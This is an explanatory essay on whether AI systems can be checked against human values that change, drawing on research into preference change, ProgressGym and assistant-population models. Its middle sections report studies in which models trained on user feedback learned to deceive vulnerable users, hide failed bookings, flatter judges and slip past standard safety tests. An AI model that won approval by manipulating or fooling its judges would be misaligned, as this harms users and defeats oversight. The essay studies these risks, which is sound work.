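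Training methods make similar choices. Training a recommender on clicks as they happen is close to optimizing real-time reward. Learning a user's preferences once and then training a chatbot on long simulated conversations is close to optimizing initial reward. Ordinary RLHF resembles optimizing final reward if each word of an answer counts as a step, because the rater judges the answer after reading all of it. If a step is a whole answer, RLHF resembles optimizing myopic reward. Carroll and colleagues stress that these matches are loose because they assume, for instance, that the system can tell what cognitive state a person is in. Without that assumption, the reward model learns a blend of many people in many states, which is a kind of privileged reward that nobody deliberately picked.

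### The same numbers, two stories

Every rule errs somewhere, and Carroll and colleagues argue that knowing how a person's values change and what each version of the person prefers isn't enough to choose between the rules case by case. They use Bob's numbers again to make this argument.

Diana is tired, and her AI trainer can either do nothing, which leaves her tired, or nudge her to exercise, which energises her. While tired, she scores being left alone at +10 and a nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at +100, and she wants the AI to nudge her even when she is too tired to want it.

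In the model, Bob and Diana have the same number of states and actions, the same scores, and the same pattern of change. Yet many people would favor Bob's original values and Diana's later ones. Any general rule based only on this structure must treat the two alike, so a rule that protects Bob's original values would also protect Diana's and leave her on the couch.

Some people will disagree about Diana, because she has said she doesn't want to be bothered and an AI that overrides her may be paternalistic. But the argument needs only one pair of cases with the same structure and different right answers, and anyone who rejects this pair can probably find another.

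A better objection is that the model leaves out morally relevant facts. Conspiracy theories are false and exercise is good for people, but none of the five parts of a DR-MDP represents either fact. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on such omissions, but reply that nobody could list everything of moral relevance in advance and get people to score it correctly, especially for a system as open-ended as a social media feed. Someone could write a rule that treats Bob's and Diana's cases differently, but they would first have to make the moral judgment that the formula was supposed to supply.

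The argument therefore shows that an examiner can't tell Bob's case from Diana's using only a record of each person's values before and after, however accurate the record. People can easily tell the cases apart because they know what the AI told Bob and Diana and whether it was true. Carroll and colleagues also prove that once someone chooses a formula for the total, a DR-MDP reduces to an ordinary decision process with a fixed reward. Changing values therefore make a difference only in the choice of formula, which the mathematics leaves open.

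### Limits of the model, and later work

Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI's designers already know every reward function a person could have and how each action would change it. They sketch how one might learn this from large numbers of people, on the assumption that people in the same cognitive state have the same values and change in the same ways. They think assuming full knowledge strengthens their conclusion, since the problem remains even when nothing is uncertain. That seems right for choosing a rule, but an examiner would also face the uncertainty.

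It is also often unclear what counts as inaction. A social media feed has to show posts in some order, and researchers who measure its influence have compared it with newest-first order, random order, other recommenders and no platform. The choice of baseline can change the result. Suppose that without the meal-planning assistant the person would have used a recipe app, which would have lowered the weight on health to 0.55. The assistant's influence is then 0.15 measured against the app, but 0.25 measured against using nothing. Carroll and colleagues still find the baseline useful for theory, and say that developers should be even more careful about influence where it is hard to define.

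The examples are deliberately small, with two or three cognitive states and invented scores. They show that each formula can fail, but not how often any of them would fail with real people.

The model cannot directly express preferences about being changed, which is its most important omission for Bob and Diana. Its reward functions score what happens in the world, not the move from one cognitive state to another. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, had already argued that researchers need to study such preferences, along with people's preferences about their own preferences. They also distinguished permissible change from manipulation. Adding these preferences to the model might distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. When Diana is tired, she may not want a nudge but still wish she were the kind of person who exercised, whereas Bob does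 not want to become a conspiracy theorist. But people's preferences about being changed can change too. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he may be delighted that somebody changed him, and the examiner would again have to decide whether to count his opinion or the original Bob's.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on the DR-MDP model and argues that requiring approval under every reward function makes alignment trivial, unless one adds a way to evaluate changes in preferences. It treats how people's judgments develop as part of what an AI should be aligned with. An examiner who did the same would still need a standard for judging whether Bob and Diana had each changed for the better.

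## Can an AI be checked against values that people do not yet hold?

An examiner might distrust today's values because an AI has influenced them or because people may come to regret them. The examiner could instead test the AI against values that nobody holds yet. Some philosophers would use the values that people would reach through ideal reflection, and some computer scientists have tried to extrapolate from past changes in values to future ones. Neither approach provides reliable reference values, but both suggest narrower tests.

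### What people would want if they knew more

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer would know every non-moral fact, imagine everyone's situation vividly, have no personal stake and no favourites, judge consistently, and otherwise be a normal human being. Firth left out moral knowledge because including it would make the definition circular. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that two such observers might still disagree, since normal people can react differently to the same facts.

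*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) turned a similar idea into a goal for a very powerful future AI. The AI would predict what existing people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act on the wishes that these predictions share. As a simple example, if someone asks for box A because they think it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, the AI should give them box B.

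Idealisation deals well with false beliefs like this one. It would probably also help Bob, whom an AI turned into a conspiracy theorist, because if he knew the theories were false, he would have little reason to want more of them.

It works less well for values, because nobody can observe what people would want after ideal reflection. An examiner could have an AI predict these idealised values for use in Carroll and colleagues' privileged reward, but the prediction would itself need to be checked. If the predictor is the AI under test, its values would be checked against its own prediction, and it could pass even if both were wrong.

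The result may also depend on the order in which a person meets the arguments. Suppose the person who gives health a weight of 0.7 and pleasure a weight of 0.3 reads two persuasive books. One moves their weight on health halfway towards 0.9, and the other moves it halfway towards 0.1. Their weight on health ends at 0.45 if they read the books in that order and at 0.65 if they read them in the reverse order.

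| Reading order | Weight on health | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Health book, then pleasure book | 0.70 → 0.80 → 0.45 | pleasure |
| Pleasure book, then health book | 0.70 → 0.40 → 0.65 | health |

The same person with the same information makes opposite choices. Rereading the books in turn doesn't settle the matter, because the weight keeps swinging between about 0.63 and 0.37, and the choice depends on when they stop. Most people are less suggestible than this, but nobody knows whether real moral reflection settles down.

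An AI may also have influenced people before the reflection starts. In this example, the meal-planning assistant's effect on how much weight its user gives to health would shrink from 0.25 to about 0.06 after the user read both books. But the effect could last if the assistant had also influenced which books the user took seriously or what kind of person they wished to be. Yudkowsky's procedure is vulnerable to this problem because it relies on people's present wishes about themselves.

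Thinking longer is safest when the problem stays fixed. A colleague doesn't need to share a mathematician's values to check a proof that took a week to find. But someone who spends ten thousand years thinking about what matters in life may end up with values that their present self would find repugnant, and their present self would struggle to tell whether they had grown wiser or their values had just drifted.

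### Extending history forwards

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked to history for a standard. They worried that AI systems trained on today's preferences would reinforce today's moral mistakes and lock them in. They instead proposed *progress alignment*, in which an AI learns how values have changed over the centuries and helps that process continue.

They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents. For each of the nine centuries, they further trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, a modern language model, on that century's text. They then taught the models to follow instructions, using about 3,000 questions and answers that were meant to be neutral about values and to fit any period. The 18 resulting models stand in for people of the past, although the main experiments used only the smaller size.

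To measure values, Qiu and colleagues took 1,868 questions from existing questionnaires and expanded the set to 5,104. In one question, a student who has missed an assignment can accept the situation or blame a family tragedy. Each model's answers give it scores on 19 dimensions, covering basic morality, social morality, values such as loyalty to one's group, and worldviews. The researchers compare two models by their cosine similarity:

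similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u and v are the models' lists of scores, u · v is the sum of the products of matching scores, and |u| is the square root of u · u. Similarity is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions, but it can be high even when the AI and its user would choose differently. The AI that failed the forced choice between health and pleasure, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 against its user's 0.4 and 0.6, would still have a similarity of 0.92.

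ProgressGym has three tasks, each of which goes through the centuries in order. In *PG-Follow*, the AI learns from the answers of each century's model and is scored on its similarity to that model. An AI that matched every century's model perfectly would score 8.

*PG-Predict* gives more credit for similarity to later centuries. For each century, the scoring rule takes the AI's highest similarity to that century's model or any later one, and adds up the results. With only three centuries, an AI with similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, from earliest to latest, would score 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.9. An AI with 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 would score 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7. The full task repeats this calculation at every step, and the maximum score is 45.

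In *PG-Coevolve*, the AI can also change people. At each step, the researchers train a simulated person on the answers of the next century's model to represent the normal course of history. They then train it on the AI's answers to represent the AI's influence. They score the simulated person by PG-Predict's rule, so the AI does well if the person it influences ends up close to later centuries. In the formal description, the AI then learns from this simulated person, but in the paper's pseudocode it learns from each century's original model, which it hasn't influenced. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, they tested how the AI changes people but not how the people it has changed affect the AI.

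Qiu and colleagues compared two kinds of training method. A *lifelong* method retrains the AI on people's current preferences at every step. An *extrapolative* method forecasts people's future preferences and trains the AI on the forecast. Suppose people preferred answer A to answer B last century (+1) but prefer B now (−1). A straight line through these points reaches −3 next century, so the method would give the preference for B three times its current weight. A more complex version fits a curve to three centuries of preferences and forecasts two centuries ahead. The researchers combined each method with RLHF and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

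For the first two tasks, this table gives the better result from two variants, one that built on the previous century's AI and one that started afresh each time.

| Method | PG-Follow (maximum 8) | PG-Predict (maximum 45) | PG-Coevolve (maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong, RLHF | 4.3 | 23.3 | 38.6 |
| Straight-line forecast, RLHF | 6.2 | 27.2 | failed |
| Curved forecast, RLHF | 6.8 | 29.5 | failed |
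| Lifelong, DPO | 7.0 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Straight-line forecast, DPO | 6.9 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Curved forecast, DPO | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

Lifelong training with DPO scored highest on PG-Predict, the prediction task, although it makes no predictions. Forecasting did improve scores with RLHF, but perhaps only by making training more stable. Repeated training sometimes left a model unable to follow instructions, and rounds in which this happened scored zero. On PG-Coevolve, the best forecasting method scored only slightly higher than the best lifelong method. Scores were higher on PG-Coevolve than on PG-Predict, probably because the simulated person trains directly on the next century's answers.

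The scores don't show that an AI can foresee moral change. They come without margins of error, and Qiu and colleagues call them exploratory. The researchers also point out that extending trends can't easily produce a new moral concept, and new concepts seem to have driven much of the moral change in history. Qiu's later paper, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), examines how people and language models reinforce each other's beliefs.

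### Standing in for people of the past

A modern model trained further on old books still draws on the modern text it learned from earlier. When asked how God and the king are related, one of the thirteenth-century models answered that God is the ultimate authority, but added that many monarchies consider the king God's appointee. That answer sounds closer to a modern encyclopedia entry than to what a medieval bishop would have said. The training text was also partly modern, because Qiu and colleagues used another language model to correct scanning errors and translate older English into modern English.

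The models for all nine centuries gave similar answers to some groups of questions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality may have been that stable, but they also concede that their models have limited ability to reflect historical trends. If the models hardly differ, an AI could score well on PG-Follow without changing at all.

More recent projects avoid modern text by training models from scratch. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained only on text published before 1931, and *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one whose training text stops at 1913. ProgressGym's documents are over 99% English, but *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models of pre-1918 Polish, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model of Classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840.

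These models aren't yet convincing substitutes for people. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions about English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Some asked for a passage that a particular kind of writer might have produced, such as an Indian nationalist historian in 1922. Talkie scored 33 and the best general-purpose model, GPT-5.6, scored 72, on a scale where authentic passages average 90. Modern models tended to exaggerate differences from present norms, for instance by making women in fiction too pious. A value check based on these exaggerated passages would make the past look more different from the present than it was.

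*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared talkie's moral verdicts with the oldest available polls on eight questions, such as whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband can support her. Talkie agreed with majority opinion on five. Coin flips would match at least five about 36% of the time. The polls are also an imperfect standard, because they all came after the period that talkie's text covers.

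Yakura and colleagues point out that surviving texts over-represent people who could write and who had ties to institutions. Even a perfect model of old text would share this weakness with the word embeddings.

### Is later better?

Improving the models of the past would not remove the assumption in ProgressGym's scoring that later values are better. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as neutral about the direction of moral progress, and they don't tell the AI which values are good. But PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve reward similarity to later centuries, whatever people believed in those centuries. Even if values had changed at random for nine centuries, the scoring would favour the later ones. People living at the end of that period would also tend to think that values had improved, because the values of recent centuries would usually be closer to their own.

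Many people think morals have declined over time. In an experiment with 240 British and American adults, Yakura and colleagues measured how many believed that people value being kind and honest less today than 100 years ago. The share fell from 61% to about 40% among those who interacted with talkie, but only from 54% to 50% among those who interacted with a modern model. A session of about 20 minutes with an AI can therefore affect whether people see history as progress, which is a problem for an examiner who wants to use history to escape AI influence.

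Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. On this view, slavery was wrong even when educated people defended it, and moral progress resembles progress in science. Later generations may know more because they have had longer to find mistakes. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that societies have moved towards liberal values over the centuries because people have come to recognise moral truths. But growing wealth, or imitation of powerful countries, might explain the same trend. *The Specification Trap*, a 2025 paper, argues that even if realism is true, it provides no way to derive the correct values from data about people's behaviour. Realists also disagree about what the moral facts are.

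Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts. On the simplest anti-realist view, calling a change progress just expresses approval of it. John C. Calhoun could have called the abolition of slavery a decline, and no moral fact would show that he was wrong. Other anti-realists think people can be mistaken by their own standards. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, argued that the United States was betraying its founding principles by allowing slavery, and one can accept that argument without believing in moral facts.

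In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give a naturalistic account of what causes moral change. They argue that humans evolved to adapt their morality to their circumstances. People who face scarcity, disease and hostile outsiders tend to care mainly about their own group, while people in safer conditions can extend their concern to strangers. Buchanan and Powell count this wider concern as progress, along with other changes such as no longer condemning harmless behaviour. Their theory implies that progress can reverse when conditions get worse. Someone could accept this whole causal explanation and still think wider concern was a mistake.

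Reversals have happened, as when France restored slavery. In 1870 the United States banned states from denying people the vote because of their race, but by the early twentieth century southern states had taken the vote from most Black men. A test in 1870 that rewarded closeness to the attitudes of 1900 could have given an AI a higher score for supporting this disenfranchisement. ProgressGym moves a century at a time, so many reversals would fall within a single step and not show up.

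People in the past would also have rejected the values that ProgressGym now treats as the correct answers. An AI with twenty-first-century values could have done very well on PG-Predict in 1250, but a bishop who tested it then would have failed it for its views on religion. Today's examiner has the same problem, because an AI that disagrees with everyone alive will fail a check against current values whether it is ahead of its time or wrong. If the examiner instead passes an AI because its values match a forecast of future values, an AI with bad values can pass whenever the forecast is also bad.

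### Checking the reasons

Examiners can still assess how an AI reasons about changes in values. People who revised their values often recorded why. Opponents of slavery argued, for example, that enslaved people suffer as others do and that skin colour has no bearing on how people deserve to be treated. An examiner could check whether an AI applies the same reasons to unsettled questions, such as how to treat farm animals, and whether it can justify any exceptions. People today can assess the AI's reasoning even if they don't yet accept its conclusion.

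An examiner can also test an AI's forecasts against past changes of mind. Yakura and colleagues suggest training a model on one person's writings up to a certain date and holding back the rest. The examiner could then see whether the model predicts which arguments changed the person's mind. If it can't, there is little reason to trust its account of what people would believe after ideal reflection. A model that passes has learned how people change their minds, including how they talk themselves into mistakes.

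For simulated reflection, the examiner could vary the order of the arguments and the time spent on them, and discard any conclusion that depends on either. This would identify the reader whose choice depended on which book came first. Even if the simulations agreed, their conclusion could still be wrong, because they would all start from the same people and use the same model of how people think.

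An AI that reasons consistently from past changes in human values can still learn from the wrong changes. In the early twentieth century, many educated people saw the forced sterilisation of people they considered unfit as progress, and they gave reasons for it. The examiner has to decide which changes were improvements before testing whether the AI has learned from them, and can only use today's values to decide.

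## Can an AI pass the check by changing the people who judge it?

A value check measures the gap between an AI's learned value model and the values of the people judging it. The gap can close because the AI learns what they value, or because they come to value what the AI already pursues. Suppose an assistant acts as if its user gave health a weight of 0.4, when the user actually gives it 0.7. Both numbers end at 0.7 if the assistant learns the user's weight, or at 0.4 if the user comes to share the assistant's. The assistant passes with the same score in both cases.

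The second outcome can happen even if the AI doesn't intend to change anyone. Training that rewards approval reinforces whatever people approved of, regardless of why. If some of the assistant's suggestions happen to make the user easier to please, training will reinforce those suggestions too.

An assistant can win undeserved approval in simpler ways than changing the user's values. It can fool the user about the facts by describing a sugary dessert as healthy, or flatter the user by praising every menu they propose. The fooled user would stop approving after reading the label, and an outsider who read the flattering conversation probably wouldn't be as impressed as the user was. But a user whose weight on health has fallen from 0.7 to 0.4 may go on choosing the dessert with full information and no flattery, and an examiner who corrected every false belief would still record 0.4.

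### When influence pays

Carroll and colleagues say an objective creates an incentive for influence only if every best policy under it influences the person. If even one best policy doesn't, there is no incentive by this definition, though training could still produce a policy that influences them.

One theorem applies to an AI that scores each step by the values the person has at the time. The person has two possible cognitive states, and one action moves them permanently from the first to the second. If the AI could get a higher long-run average score after that change than the best it could get without ever changing the person, then over a long enough horizon every best policy changes the person.

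The AI can make up any one-off loss from changing someone, however large, if it has enough later steps. Suppose it earns 10 points a step if it leaves the person alone. If it changes them, it loses 100 points in one step and earns 12 in every later step. Over 57 steps, changing them earns −100 + 56 × 12 = 572 points, and leaving them alone earns 570. The changed person is only slightly easier to please, but influence is the better policy over 57 or more steps.

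Real people can change back, and training often fails to find the best policy. The points a person gives before and after changing may also not be comparable. But the incentive to change users remains, because a developer who trains on ratings normally counts a thumbs-up from a changed user the same as one from an unchanged user.

The theorem seems to favour short horizons. Some researchers had recommended them to prevent influence, but others had given examples of influence that was rewarded within a single step. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by describing three effects of the horizon.

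A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because an AI trained on single replies can't learn a strategy that takes ten conversations. It also gives the gains from influence more time to outweigh the losses, as in the 57-step example. But a longer horizon can also remove an incentive to influence people, because later harm then counts against the influence.

Clickbait is an example of this last effect. Suppose a trusting reader scores an honest article at 5 and a clickbait article at 7, while a reader disillusioned by clickbait scores every article at 1. A myopic recommender chooses clickbait, but one that plans two articles ahead gets 5 + 7 = 12 by starting with the honest article and 7 + 1 = 8 by starting with clickbait. It therefore starts with the honest article, and if it replans after each article, it never shows the clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding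 clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

The same kind of influence can show any combination of these effects, so an examiner can't tell from the horizon alone whether a system has a reason to influence its judges.

### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of what training on approval can do. The researchers started with a small version of Llama 3 that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

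The model worked in four settings: giving emotional support, booking tickets, advising people who were considering something harmful, and answering political questions. In each setting, the simulated users rewarded the wrong things. For example, some liked hearing support for a harmful plan, and some couldn't see that a booking had failed. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging harmful plans, hiding failed bookings and agreeing with extreme political views. Larger models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, also became much more harmful.

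Few real users would reward such behaviour, so Williams and colleagues ran the emotional-support setting again with most users giving sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged harm only when talking to them. It did so even when the descriptions didn't call those users gullible.

If 2% of users are vulnerable, a survey of 50 random users would have a 36% chance of including none of them (0.98⁵⁰). A larger survey would probably include some, but they would report being satisfied, because the model had learned what earned their approval.

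The researchers tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. Mixing in standard safety training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the automated judge was worse at recognising.

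Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. The extra safety data improved the test scores but left much of the harm in place, so someone relying on the scores would have concluded that it had worked. Reading the models' reasoning wouldn't have helped much either, because a trained model that reasoned in writing before replying almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user.

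These results show what training can produce if some people give this kind of feedback, not how often real people give it. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and training became unstable when the researchers tried up to ten exchanges. Most of the trained models fooled or flattered their judges without changing what the judges valued. The advice setting came closest to changing it, because the model persuaded undecided users to take the harmful action, and the simulation then gave them a good experience that raised their later ratings. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic.

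### Do people reward flattery?

A model is *sycophantic* if it tells users what they want to hear when it should correct or challenge them. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment in which Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot. People whose chatbot validated their views enjoyed it more and were keener to use it again than people whose chatbot challenged them, but the challenged group felt they had learned more. A chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effects as the validating one. An examiner would therefore rank the chatbots differently by how much people liked them than by how much people felt they had learned.

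Larger datasets show a weaker preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Meta researchers Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) analysed three datasets of human comparisons between AI answers. They measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. The margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user was right.

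The exceptions matter for values. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the study classed as invalid, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. People may judge differently when choosing an answer they like than when asked to think about values. The study used a language model to classify claims as invalid. Its labels matched human labels about 92% of the time on a validation set, but its moral judgments are the kind a value check should test.

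Training can turn a slight bias into a strong one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of RLHF in which

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high-reward answers. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 30% of the time and corrects it the other 70%, and raters prefer the endorsement in 60% of comparisons. If all endorsements get one score and all corrections another, the endorsement score would be 0.41 points higher under the reward model described earlier. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.5.

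| Strength of training (β) | Endorsement if 60% of raters prefer it | Endorsement if 40% of raters prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |

With strong training, the model endorses the false belief more often than raters preferred that answer. In reality, scores vary within each kind of answer, and a few flattering answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average. In this analysis, training can only amplify a tendency the model already has, so a model that never endorsed false beliefs wouldn't start. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, reward gaps of this kind were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

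But human approval may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training, using three sycophancy benchmarks. After learning to imitate example answers, but before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Earlier evidence on models that had only learned to predict text was mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one study found sycophancy in such models, but the result didn't replicate on OpenAI's models.

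This is good evidence that not all sycophancy comes from preference training, but it doesn't conflict with the experiments by Williams and colleagues. Yang and colleagues studied models with 3 to 8 billion parameters trained on fixed datasets, while Williams and colleagues kept collecting feedback on whatever the model had just learned to do. The example answers may also reflect earlier approval, if their writers chose them because people liked them. Shapira and colleagues cite an account in which OpenAI attributed a lapse in a model's behaviour to weighting short-term feedback too heavily.

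Sycophancy makes a value check easier to pass when the AI knows the judge's views. In one of Yang and colleagues' benchmarks, users describe their beliefs and then ask which of two positions the model supports. The finished models chose the user's side 92 to 94% of the time. Such a model could pass a check set by someone who cares mostly about health and another set by someone who cares mostly about pleasure, without having learned anything about either person beforehand.

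Personal information can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. An assistant needs personal information to serve its user well, so a test that removed all of it would not show how the assistant behaves in ordinary use.

An examiner can expose some mirroring by telling the same story from both sides. Another of the benchmarks includes quarrels retold from the other party's point of view, and counts a model as sycophantic if it says that whoever is telling the story was not at fault. A model can rightly suggest different dinners to people with different tastes, but the two parties to a quarrel can't both be right that the other was solely to blame.

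### Does winning approval change people's values?

Researchers have good evidence that AI systems can fool and flatter judges, but they haven't shown that training on approval produces an AI that wins approval by changing people's values.

*AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes the closest evidence, an experiment by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a flattering AI about a conflict, people were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise. On one exploratory measure, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% without the flattery. People also trusted the flattering AI more and were keener to use it again.

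This may be only because the AI convinced people that the other person started the quarrel, not because it changed their values. Approval of real conversations, as in the Claude study, is ambiguous in the same way. An examiner could tell a change in values from a change in beliefs about the facts by holding the facts of the quarrel constant, as with the car ban.

### Could an AI corrupt values while trying to help?

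The examples so far involve rewards for approval, but some alignment researchers have argued since at least 2018 that an AI sincerely trying to do what people want could also corrupt their values. People's moral judgments may be reliable only in fairly familiar situations, much as machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data. A helpful AI could give people new powers faster than they learn to use them well, or invent pleasures they can't resist. If people asked it for help with moral questions, it could produce arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

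Considering more arguments can make this worse. Suppose one in a hundred arguments an AI might offer would persuade its user to accept a serious moral mistake, and the user would find those arguments more convincing than any sound one. If the AI considers ten arguments and presents the most convincing, the chance of a harmful one is about 10%. If it considers a hundred, the chance is 63%. A user persuaded by a harmful argument may still sincerely believe that the AI helped.

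One reply is that people can reason carefully and notice when their intuitions are unreliable. Human reasoning has worked in situations far removed from those in which it evolved. But people also use it to defend what they already want to believe, so their intuitions and arguments can be wrong at the same time. Careful reasoning may protect people against human persuaders and still fail against an AI that searches through many more arguments.

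A second reply is that a well-meaning AI would know about this danger. It could help people work out what they value, and avoid irreversible actions until they had. It seems right that the AI should try to do this, but trying may not be enough. To decide which effects are serious and irreversible, the AI would already need some idea of what people value, and if it avoided every risk of influence, it might hardly be able to help.

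Others accept the danger but consider it less urgent than building AI systems that try to do what people want. They point out that technology and competition would change people's values even without AI. They also suggest protecting some people from outside pressure while those people reflect at their own pace, and giving them authority later. Critics reply that AI may speed up harmful changes more than it speeds up moral understanding. Most people also give little thought to how their values will develop, so they might never ask for such protection, and an AI that did only what they asked wouldn't provide it.

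## What happens when AI systems and a whole population shape each other's values?

When millions of people use AI systems that learn from them, the systems pick up people's values, people adjust to the systems, and the systems then learn from the people they have influenced. Researchers have studied this loop mainly with mathematical models. In one model, personal assistants slow down changes in their users' values, although the assistants stay as close to their users as ever. In another, an AI repeats a group's opinions back to it until everyone is confident in a false opinion. Data from real use show that people's writing has become somewhat less varied, but don't yet show the same for their values.

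### Assistants that hold their users back

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. V stands for a person's values and M for the assistant's learned value model of that person. E, the "environment", is the set of values that would serve the person best in current social conditions. For a single person, the two equations are

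dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

In the first equation, experience moves the person's values towards E at rate w, while the assistant pulls them towards its model of those values at rate α. In the second, the assistant's model moves towards the person's values at rate λ. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but α measures how hard the assistant pulls the person's values, not how accurately it has learned them.

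The assistant pulls backwards because it learned M from the person's past, as when it keeps suggesting last year's favourite meals.

Suppose E moves in one direction at a constant speed v. Eventually V and M move at the same speed, each some distance behind:

person's distance behind E = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

assistant's distance behind the person = v/λ

The table uses the paper's default rates, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, with a drift of 0.002 per step.

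| Assistant's pull (α) | Person behind environment | Assistant behind environment | Gap between assistant and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

The gap stays at 0.02 because the assistant's model moves by a tenth of the gap at each step and has to move 0.002 to keep up. But with α = 0.4, that gap pulls the person back by 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 per step, four times the drift. The person falls further behind until the environment's pull is strong enough to offset this.

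A value check that compares the assistant with its current user measures only the last column. It gives the same score to an assistant with no influence and to one whose influence has left its user five times as far behind.

Tomašev and colleagues prove that in this model a stronger pull always increases the total error, so the error is smallest with no pull. Faster learning by the assistant also helps, because the person's lag depends on the ratio of α to λ. With α = 0.4, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.4 would cut the lag from 0.20 to 0.08.

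### When influence improves the score

A society's norms depend partly on what its members value. In an extension of the model, the environment also moves towards the population's average values, at a rate κ. Its speed then falls from v to

v / [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)]

With κ = 0.05, the environment moves at half its original speed if assistants have no pull, and at a sixth of its original speed if α = 0.4. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", because people held back by their assistants also hold back their institutions. The gap between assistant and person also shrinks, from 0.01 to 0.0033, because assistants can keep up with a slower society more easily. The assistants that slow society most would therefore score best on a value check.

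Something similar happens if a developer trains every assistant towards one fixed set of values. Suppose two groups never meet, their circumstances favour values of +1 and −1, and the developer's values are at 0. If the developer's values and the user's influence each assistant's model equally, the model settles halfway between them.

| Assistant's pull (α) | The two groups | Their assistants | Gap within each group |
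|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 and −1 | +0.5 and −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | +0.5 and −0.5 | +0.25 and −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | +0.2 and −0.2 | +0.1 and −0.1 | 0.1 |

As the pull grows, the assistants appear to fit their users better, but only because the users have moved towards the developer's values. The two groups also lose most of their differences, even though they never speak to each other.

### Sudden changes and the trust trap

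Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people with assistants and abruptly moved the environment. People whose assistants pulled more strongly took longer to recover. In one 150-step run with a large shock at step 30, people recovered quickly when α was 0.1 but stayed far from the new environment when it was 0.5. The paper describes the second group as trapped.

"Delayed" may be a better word, because the paper's appendix proves that the effects of a single shock always fade. With the default learning rates, the equations for one person imply that about 6% of the shock would remain at the end of such a run with the weaker pull, and about 37% with the stronger one. A delay that long could still do a lot of harm.

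People in the model use an assistant more when it matches their values. The probability of use is

P = exp(−γ × gap²)

where γ, set to 5 by default, measures how much a mismatch puts people off. At a gap of 0.02, people use the assistant 99.8% of the time, whether they are 0.04 or 0.20 behind the environment. This is the *trust trap*: people keep relying on an assistant that agrees with them while both fall behind.

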